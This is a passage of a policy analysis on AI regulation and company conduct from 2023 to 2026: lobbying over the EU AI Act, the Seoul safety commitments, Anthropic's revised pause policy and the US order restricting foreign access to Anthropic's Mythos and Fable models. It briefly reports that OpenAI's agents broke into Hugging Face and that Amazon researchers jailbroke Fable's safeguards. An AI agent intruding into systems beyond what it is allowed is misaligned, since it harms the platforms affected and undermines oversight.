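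OpenAI also wanted companies to be able to update their systems quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told TIME in June 2023, "They got what they asked for." She was talking about the European Parliament's draft, and her remark fits the final law less well. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models, but the final Act requires every developer of such a model to document it and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI avoided the high-risk label but took on these new duties. It told TIME that it had supported creating a separate category for general-purpose models.

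It is unclear how far OpenAI's lobbying caused any of this. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and some of the requests were reasonable. For example, a program that drafts a job advertisement is less worrying than one that picks whom to hire. OpenAI described its own safety measures as industry-leading, but Daniel Leufer of Access Now, quoted by Perrigo, said that it resisted when anyone suggested making them the legal minimum. He summarised its message as "trust us to self-regulate".

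In London, also in May 2023, Altman told reporters that OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He later said the company had no plans to leave. His positions in Washington and Europe were technically consistent, because a licence for the most powerful systems need not cover a model like GPT-3, which the 2022 paper was about. But a European official could reasonably notice that Altman was keener on regulation in the US, where Congress was not about to pass a binding law, than in the EU, which was about to pass one.

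### Who signed the European code

Companies can show that they meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, along with the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

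Meta refused to sign the code. Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the Act, as Euronews (2025) reported. Meta must still comply with the Act and has to prove its compliance some other way.

Signing the EU code of practice is weak evidence that a developer wants strict rules, because signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Thirteen independent experts drew up the code (The Standard, *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*), but Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened it and made protections for human rights optional. Meta evidently still found the code too demanding.

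### American law, and OpenAI's change of position

The United States had no comparable federal law. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which would have removed most of the binding rules that American developers faced at home. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) reports that OpenAI proposed that any federal requirements be voluntary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposed the ban and, in the New York Times, called for regulation.

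Brennan and colleagues distrusted this too. They feared a federal law that would require little disclosure from companies and stop states from requiring more. They cited facial recognition as a precedent. When campaigners called for bans in 2019, several technology companies said they favoured regulation, and Washington state later passed a law with Microsoft's support. The law relied on optional audits, although many campaigners wanted to stop the police from using the technology at all.

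As far as the public record shows, most political money has gone towards promoting lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues report that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the founders of a super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Its backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Brockman's support makes OpenAI's public calls for regulation harder to take at face value, although it is not the same as a company donation.

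On 9 September 2026 OpenAI changed its position and asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessment, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting among the requests. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also asked for evaluation gates, meaning tests before a developer may deploy a model. By then, the public knew that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and pressure for legislation was growing.

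OpenAI also backed four California bills. One of them, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent evaluation of AI systems. The governor signed it the day OpenAI published its statement, so the endorsement came too late to affect whether it passed. OpenAI conceded that it had previously declined to endorse some of the four bills. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* says the company had lobbied against some of them.

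Three days later, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. He proposed three steps, summarised in Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. First, outside evaluators would get employee-level access, which Anthropic and OpenAI both promised that month. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits. Third, governments, including authoritarian ones, would coordinate internationally. Altman and Musk said they agreed with him, though neither endorsed the whole plan.

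In January, Amodei described transparency laws as the right place to start, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). On 30 November he asked for more, announcing five principles for legislation in a post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). One was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones.

### Shutting out rivals, or keeping the rules weak

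Critics accuse the developers both of wanting rules that shut out rivals and of wanting rules too weak to constrain anyone. The first charge usually comes from supporters of light regulation. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he dismissed plans for a body that would test models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes both remarks. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy compliance costs would crush new companies and benefit large ones.

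If this were the main motive, developers would likely ask for expensive requirements that also cover small companies, and for limits on open-weight models. In 2026, OpenAI instead asked that the national rules apply only to the handful of companies building the most powerful models, and said that Congress should not use the rules to restrict open-weight models.

Using regulation against competitors came up in only three of Wei's 17 interviews. One expert thought the idea made little sense when training a model could cost a billion dollars, which by itself keeps most companies out. Another said developers had no profitable business to protect yet. That was a fair point in early 2024, but by September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public.

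A legal limit on the pace of development could also protect the leading companies by making them harder to overtake, depending on whom it covered. Amodei's essay called for "regulation that targets all US frontier AI companies", and a limit on those companies alone would help foreign developers catch up. His third step, an international agreement, would remove that advantage, so a country that hopes to build its own frontier models could reasonably see it as a request to stay behind. China's Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

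Civil society groups more often accuse companies of wanting weak rules, and most of Wei's interviewees also worried about rules that were too weak or missing. If the accusation is right, we would expect companies to praise regulation in general but resist particular duties, prefer voluntary standards, and support a national law mainly to override stricter state laws. OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits this well. It asked for lighter treatment in its 2022 paper, later proposed voluntary federal requirements, and opposed separate state rules. Wei and colleagues also observe that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

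The accusation of wanting weak rules fits OpenAI's position since September 2026 less well, because the company asked for mandatory rules and said it would support state laws until Congress acted. Anthropic is the hardest to accuse of this, at least since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed limiting the speed of Anthropic's most valuable work. Brennan's worry about mild disclosure laws was reasonable given what Amodei was asking for in 2025, but Amodei's proposals have since gone well beyond disclosure.

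The two charges can both be true of the same rule. A former congressional staffer told Wei that large companies may want the law to require what they already do. They would then have little to change, while competitors would have to spend money to catch up. This is a reason to compare any proposed standard with the developers' existing practice. To judge the charges, it would also help to know whether a future federal law blocks stricter state laws and whether it lets a regulator stop a release.

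Overall, the evidence is stronger for the charge that developers want weak rules, especially before 2026, but it concerns particular companies at particular times. Meta refused to sign a code that Anthropic signed, and Brockman helped fund a campaign for light regulation about a year before his company asked for mandatory rules.

### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but turns them into fears. Others have since used the idea against the developers. A developer who warns that a model could help to build a weapon is also telling investors and customers that the model is very powerful. Quartz called an essay that Amodei published in January 2026 a "positioning statement". Alberto says the September essay could be read as a marketing ploy before the share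 sale, among other readings, though he chose to take Amodei at his word.

The usual example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model. OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, at first withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that the model now looks primitive and argues that people should demand evidence for later warnings. They should, but a precaution that proves unnecessary can still be sincere. It is hard to know in advance what a new kind of system will do.

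If warnings are advertising, they should be vague, cost the company nothing and appear when it needs attention. The September essay fits on timing, since Anthropic was preparing its share sale, but less well on cost. Amodei says Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. That would be expensive for a company in a close race, although outsiders have only his word for the delay and the reason. Anthropic's admission about the three hacked organisations also seems unlikely to attract business customers.

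A self-serving warning can still be true. Sacks himself said in 2025 that loss of control and large-scale unemployment were legitimate worries, but complained that the companies exaggerated them.

### Belief, expertise and Europe's own lobbying

The developers' defenders argue first that the calls for regulation are sincere. One of Wei's interviewees thought some companies were genuinely committed to protecting public health and safety. Amodei has been asking for testing and auditing since he testified to the Senate in 2023, before his company had much of a market to defend. Some employees believe the warnings. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, accused both leading companies of "gambling with our lives". But sincerity is only a partial answer, because people can sincerely favour regulation that suits them.

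Lawmakers also need the companies' knowledge. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where outsiders know little about the most advanced systems. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to people with expertise, who have an interest in the answer. A former congressional staffer gave Wei the example of a hearing on cryptocurrency, where the industry's witnesses, some of them former senior officials, mixed useful information with points that served their employer. Excluding the companies would leave lawmakers worse informed, but lawmakers could depend on them less by paying for independent experts and requiring officials to disclose their meetings.

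Proposals for industry-run oversight are harder to defend on these grounds. Demis Hassabis, who stepped down as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026 to work on governance and other questions, has promoted a standards body run as a public-private partnership. *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, a comment in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, welcomes the calls for caution but objects that companies would have too much influence over how such a body operates and who funds it. It also suggests that Amodei may be trying to pre-empt government regulation. The companies' expertise is a reason to consult them, but it doesn't follow that they should decide how much risk everyone else accepts.

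European companies and governments behaved in much the same way when Europe had companies of its own to protect. In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for the most general models. Mistral, a French start-up founded that year, wanted looser rules. Its lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who held shares in the company. Two of Wei's interviewees independently cited him as an example of the revolving door between government and industry. Other interviewees said that lobbyists in Europe also appealed to national interests to win favourable treatment for local companies.

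The final Act kept binding duties for general-purpose models, though lighter ones than Parliament had wanted. Mistral's conduct suggests that companies lobby for lenient rules more because they are developers than because they are American. A European government that replaces an American model with a French one should expect similar pressure on its regulators, and its own ministers would probably be more sympathetic to the company.

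## From 2023: voluntary safety promises and whether they were kept

While lobbying over binding rules, American developers made safety promises directly to foreign governments at summits in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. Nobody could force the developers to keep these promises, so their record since then is some evidence of how far other countries can rely on a company's voluntary commitments.

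### Bletchley and Seoul

On 2 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, ten countries and the EU agreed with a group of companies to work together on testing the next generation of AI models before and after release. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and France's Mistral. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, does not list China among the governments. It set no deadline and did not specify what a company had to hand over.

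Under the plan, each government would ensure that outsiders tested the models developed in its country and, where it safely could, share the results with countries where people would use them. Since most frontier models are American, this left most of the responsibility with Washington. Britain set up AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, at the same summit. In a press release, the UK government presented the plan as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models were safe.

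The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced in Seoul in May 2024, were more exact. Sixteen companies signed at first, nine of them American. The others came from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. Britain added more names later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the total reached twenty. In the copy of the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to:

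1. Assess the risks of their frontier models throughout their life, including before deployment.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it.
3. Explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds.
4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
5. Keep improving their ability to do all this.
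6. Assign people and resources to the work.
7. Tell the public how they are carrying it out, unless that would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.
8. Explain how outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks, "if at all".

The only deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025, by which each company was to publish a safety framework describing how it manages severe risks. The text includes no penalty and names nobody to decide whether a company has complied. Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons.

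Foreign governments also get less information than the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Companies are supposed to share details they cannot publish with "trusted actors", including their home government, which for OpenAI and Google is the US government. A German or Kenyan ministry, for example, can therefore count only on the public version.

### How researchers have graded the companies

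By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework. All three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all have one, so the main American developers kept their promise to publish a framework, though not necessarily on time.

The content of the frameworks is less impressive. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian company, last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the standards borrowed from older industries do not fully explain the low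 scores.

The wording of the frameworks matters more to a foreign government than their scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who has the final say. An outsider cannot easily show that a company has broken a promise like that. However, Stelling and colleagues graded only the written frameworks, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

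Companies scored higher on an earlier set of promises. In July 2023 seven American companies made eight commitments to the White House, covering areas such as testing, information sharing and protecting model weights, and nine more companies joined later. The Seoul text repeats many of these commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, Apple 13%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, though a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it.

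The two studies are compatible because Wang and colleagues gave credit for evidence that a company had taken a promised step at all, while Stelling and colleagues asked whether its plans would satisfy a demanding risk manager. Together they suggest that the leading developers did much of what they had promised, and that the promises did not require much.

The Future of Life Institute published the most recent grading, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public material up to 3 June and a survey that five of the companies answered. The scores use the American scale, where an A is 4.0. Some of the results are below, with each company's record on the Seoul framework.

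| Company | Country | Overall grade | Information sharing | Seoul safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | B+ | Published |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | B- | Published |
| Google DeepMind | US (based in London) | C (2.01) | B- | Published |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | Published |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | China | D- (0.88) | D | Signed, not published |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | D | Did not sign |
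| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D | Published |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | D- | Did not sign |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | D- | Signed, not published |

The institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards. Secretive companies also do badly because the graders have little information about them. The ranking is probably more reliable than the absolute grades, which depend on how worried the graders are.

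Some of the facts in the index do not depend on its grades. OpenAI said in its survey answers that it had no written requirement to report serious incidents to any outside body. The EU code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, calls for such reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Foreign governments may have cared more about these bans than about most of the promises made in Seoul.

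### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest dispute over the Seoul commitments concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April a Google product head told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow once the model was ready for full production. According to TIME, Google had by then already opened the model to all its hundreds of millions of free users.

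Google did not answer when Fortune (2025) asked whether the British or American government institute had tested the model. Google published a short model card, a document describing the model and its tests, 22 days after the release. A longer version on 28 April gave results for specific dangerous abilities and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

In July a member of parliament asked the British government whether Google had complied. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, and she welcomed Google's latest framework. Her full reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), contains no judgement on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Britain had co-hosted the summit, and its own institute was one of the possible testers.

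On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, which three more have since signed. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish a timetable for future safety reports;
- name the governments and independent groups that test each model, and when they do so.

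Google DeepMind answered that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. It told TIME that the others included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it also said it had given the model to AISI only after the release.

Whether Google broke its word depends on the promise. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* claims only that the company violated the spirit of the first commitment, on assessing risks before deployment. That limited claim is sensible, because Google says it ran its own tests before the release and the commitment calls for outside tests only "as appropriate". The campaigners have a better case on the eighth commitment, which requires companies to explain how governments take part. Google did not explain this for five months, even when reporters asked. The commitment has no deadline, so Google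 could argue that its August statement fulfilled it, but an explanation that comes after five months is of little use to anyone deciding whether to adopt the model.

The letter singled out Google partly because DeepMind is in London, but other companies had similar lapses. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), Meta's report on Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and still had no safety report for it by the end of August.

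### Getting a model before release

An AI security institute can test a model before release only if the developer gives it access. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to do this. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the British institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Access later improved, and the institute became one of the few bodies outside the United States that regularly got early access to American models.

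Britain has no law requiring developers to provide their models for testing before release. A developer can refuse to provide a model, provide it after release, as Google did, or allow too little time or access for a thorough test. The Seoul text does not help Britain, which is not the home government of any of the main American developers.

British ministers could have changed this. Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. In February 2025 there were reports that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. An institute that depends on the companies' goodwill also has a reason to be polite about them in public, which may explain why the minister's answer on Gemini was mild.

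A foreign tester needs the consent of the company and, at least sometimes, that of the US government. The US order that cut off foreign access to Mythos lasted from 12 to 30 June 2026, as AFP reported in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at Washington's request, before opening the model to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

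University researchers outside the United States are in a weaker position than AISI. In Seoul, the companies promised to explain whether academics take part in their risk assessments, but did not promise to include any. A university team without a special agreement has to test a closed model as an ordinary customer, after release and with only black-box access. The June order denied researchers without American nationality even this access to the models it covered.

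Testing a model's safeguards can also mean trying to make it misbehave. Vinh Nguyen, in his essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists "safe harbor" among the needs of independent evaluators, meaning protection for people who do such work in good faith. Researchers abroad can study open-weight models much more freely, but many of those are Chinese, and the results may not apply to the American models that most worry the researchers' governments.

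### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was a template for the frameworks that companies later promised in Seoul. The original version committed Anthropic not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low, and to pause if those safeguards were not ready.

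Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on, and the world might be no safer or even less safe.

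This is a serious argument because, with several companies close together at the frontier, a pause by one would delay dangerous capabilities only briefly and would reduce the influence of a company that takes the danger seriously. But the competition was already visible when Anthropic made the promise in 2023, and every other developer can make the same argument. Stelling and colleagues had warned that companies that measure their risks against their competitors' could end up lowering standards together. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and its graders urged Anthropic to restore its pledge.

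The change is also hard to reconcile with the fourth Seoul commitment, under which companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitment makes no exception for a company with a close competitor. Anthropic can reply that signatories set their own thresholds and may revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic did explain its change. If that reply is right, even the strongest commitment in the Seoul text placed only a weak limit on companies.

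Under the old policy, whether Anthropic would stop depended on how dangerous the model was. It now also depends on how far ahead Anthropic believes it is, which foreign governments and other outsiders can't check. By Amodei's account, the company did delay a major training run after dropping the pledge, but the delay was voluntary, and no other country could have enforced it.

By mid-2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause in frontier development, provided that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time under terms that others could verify. Neither promised to pause first. These conditions shift responsibility from the companies to governments, which would have to negotiate and enforce the terms.

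Some of these promises now also have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note, however, that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it may also give them a reason to promise less, because a vague framework is harder to violate.

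### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. These evaluators would see far more than the Seoul commitments entitle outsiders to see. The companies may remove only limited sensitive or legally privileged material from what the evaluators publish.

Other countries would benefit mainly by reading the evaluators' reports. Nguyen describes no role for foreign governments in choosing the evaluators or deciding what they examine. Foreign nationals may also have difficulty getting employee-level access if the US government again restricts who can use the most capable models. In the same month, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so it became more open to evaluators it chose without becoming more open to an allied government.

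Nguyen wants the companies to pay into an independent non-profit fund to finance evaluators, and Congress to authorise a self-regulatory organisation to certify the evaluators and enforce standards. The US Commerce Department would be responsible for this organisation, working with the Treasury, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. His plan would make the evaluators less dependent on the companies and could give allies better evidence. But it would put the system under American security institutions, which are the source of some foreign governments' doubts.

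The White House accord of 29 September offers other countries less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. These would be real improvements at companies such as xAI, if they happen. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks they read had no role for internal audit.

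However, no foreign government is a party to the accord or receives the audit reports. The companies made their Seoul promises at an international summit, and British parliamentarians could hold Google to commitments that their own government had helped announce. Those parliamentarians have no comparable standing under an agreement between American companies and an American president.

### Developers elsewhere publish less

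Much of the case against American developers comes from documents they published themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all filed detailed reports under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process. Mistral has not, and neither have the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute index, though China is not in the G7. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed descriptions of how they want their models to behave. Meta and xAI have not filed Hiroshima reports either, so only some American companies are this open.

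Chinese companies disclose less about safety than the leading American ones. Figures from Concordia, a Beijing-based AI safety consultancy, show that only five of China's ten leading AI companies reported safety evaluation results between June 2025 and May 2026, according to NDTV's *As US Warns Of AI Risks, China Calls It 'Fear Marketing'*. Chinese developers must register their models and get official approval before release, which American developers don't have to do at home. But Chinese law does not require them to test whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and foreigners see little of what the authorities learn.

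DeepSeek never made the Seoul commitments, so it cannot break them. Open weights partly make up for missing safety reports, since a competent institute can test a DeepSeek or Mistral model without permission, but few countries have such an institute. Europe has another option with Mistral because the company has signed the EU code of practice. If a Mistral model is advanced enough to fall under the code's safety chapter, the EU's AI Office can ask for the framework that Mistral promised in Seoul and has not published.

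## 2025 to July 2026: Washington's power over American AI companies

On the evening of 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its two newest models. Within five hours, nobody could use them. Until then, Washington's power over American companies had affected foreigners mainly through sanctions, trade threats and government purchasing. The June order used export controls, which require a company to get a licence before sending a technology abroad or sharing it with a foreigner.

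### Sanctions and trade threats

When the US government sanctions someone, American companies generally may not serve that person, wherever they live. In February 2025 the government sanctioned Karim Khan, the British chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), because of the court's cases concerning Israel and the United States. That May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider.

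Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC, but acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that ended with Khan's disconnection. Both versions can be true, because the court could keep its contract while one official lost his account. Neither version establishes whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has been under US sanctions since 2025 and no longer has access to American digital services, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council also cites Adobe, which suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after an American executive order. But the council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services, such as office software, is unlikely.

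Washington has also threatened foreign governments that regulate American platforms. In August 2025 Trump warned countries with digital taxes or regulations that he would raise tariffs on their exports and restrict their access to American technology and chips. Canada had dropped its digital services tax in June, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU, by contrast, fined Musk's platform X €120 million in December. Later that month the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's law on platforms, from entering the United States.

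Scott (2025) observes in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance* that many in Washington see strict foreign rules for large platforms as unfair trade barriers. The complaint has some basis, because most of the largest platforms are American and the rules therefore fall mainly on American companies. But a government that wants to regulate an American AI developer now has to consider that this may start a trade dispute.

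### The "full AI technology stack"

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan that aimed to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". An executive order set up a programme to export the "full AI technology stack", from chips and data centres to models, security and applications. Groups of American companies would offer these as packages, with help from US diplomacy and public finance.

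The offer was attractive because a country without an AI industry could buy a working system instead of assembling one. The new policy was also more generous than the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which set country-by-country limits on chip exports and which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. That August, Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told Asian ministers that "American AI is open for business".

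Scott thinks many countries would once have eagerly accepted such a plan. By 2025, trade threats and sudden changes in American policy had made even close allies hesitate. The White House described its goal as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Officials in several capitals took this as an invitation to become dependent on the United States.

A hospital system that buys chips, cloud services and models from different countries can replace one supplier at a time. If it buys them all from American companies, the US government has power over all of them. American AI export packages also had to comply with US export controls, so any later change in those controls could affect the buyer.

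Kratsios took a softer line at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy". Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary during the Snowden affair, argues that no country, including the United States and China, can build the whole AI stack alone. If he is right, every country will depend on foreign suppliers, and a supplier's reliability matters more than its nationality. He thinks the June order therefore badly damaged the export plan, since it withheld the best American models from the customers the administration was trying to win.

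### The Pentagon and "any lawful use"

The US government can also put pressure on developers as a large customer. In late February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that Anthropic allow his department "any lawful use" of its models. Amodei objected to two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026).

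The talks broke down, and in March the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. No American company had received this label before. The government usually reserves it for suppliers such as China's Huawei, which it suspects of putting backdoors for spying in its products. Trump also told the rest of the government to stop using Anthropic's tools.

There is a reasonable case for the department's demand. In a democracy the law decides what the armed forces may do, and commanders may not want a supplier's terms of service to add further limits. Amodei answered that some uses could be legal and still undermine democratic values. The disagreement was a good reason for the department to buy its AI elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why the department put a domestic company in the same category as a suspected spy.

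Anthropic challenged the designation in court, and by July 2026 one federal court had ruled for the company and another against it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls the designation "legally dubious" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

The dispute was partly reassuring for foreign governments because it showed that American developers do not always do what Washington wants. Anthropic had refused its own country's military and accepted the consequences. But Amodei's objection to mass *domestic* surveillance did not cover people in other countries. The label also showed other developers what could happen to them if they refused. Prospect concluded that bans and threats against American companies would push governments to develop their own tools. The French council wrote in June that the American approach had come to resemble China's, because in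 both countries the state asserts control over AI companies.

### Project Glasswing

The dispute over the Mythos models began with a restriction that Anthropic itself imposed. From April 2026 the company shared Mythos Preview by invitation only, through Project Glasswing, because it thought a wide release was too risky. It invited organisations that could use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. By early June about 200 firms had access, including Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

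At first all the participants were American. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain about this before the government had intervened. Other countries benefited indirectly, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw in its software, its customers abroad get the fix too. But a Frankfurt bank that had written its own payment software would have got no such help. Anthropic was extending access to fifteen partner countries when the June order interrupted it.

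### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. He had dropped an earlier version that set the period at 90 days.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable was for the general public, and the system passed questions about certain subjects, such as cybersecurity or biology, to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had told the government several times about the planned release of Fable and had heard no objection.

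Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of what happened next. All times are Washington time.

- **Thursday evening, 11 June:** Amazon called administration officials about a report in which its researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.
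- **Friday morning:** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to one of them.
- **1 p.m.:** By Anthropic's account, the government called and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.
- **5:21 p.m.:** Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter.
- **About 10 p.m.:** Users lost access to Fable.

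The June 2026 directive barred all foreign nationals except lawful permanent residents from using both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The ban included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees.

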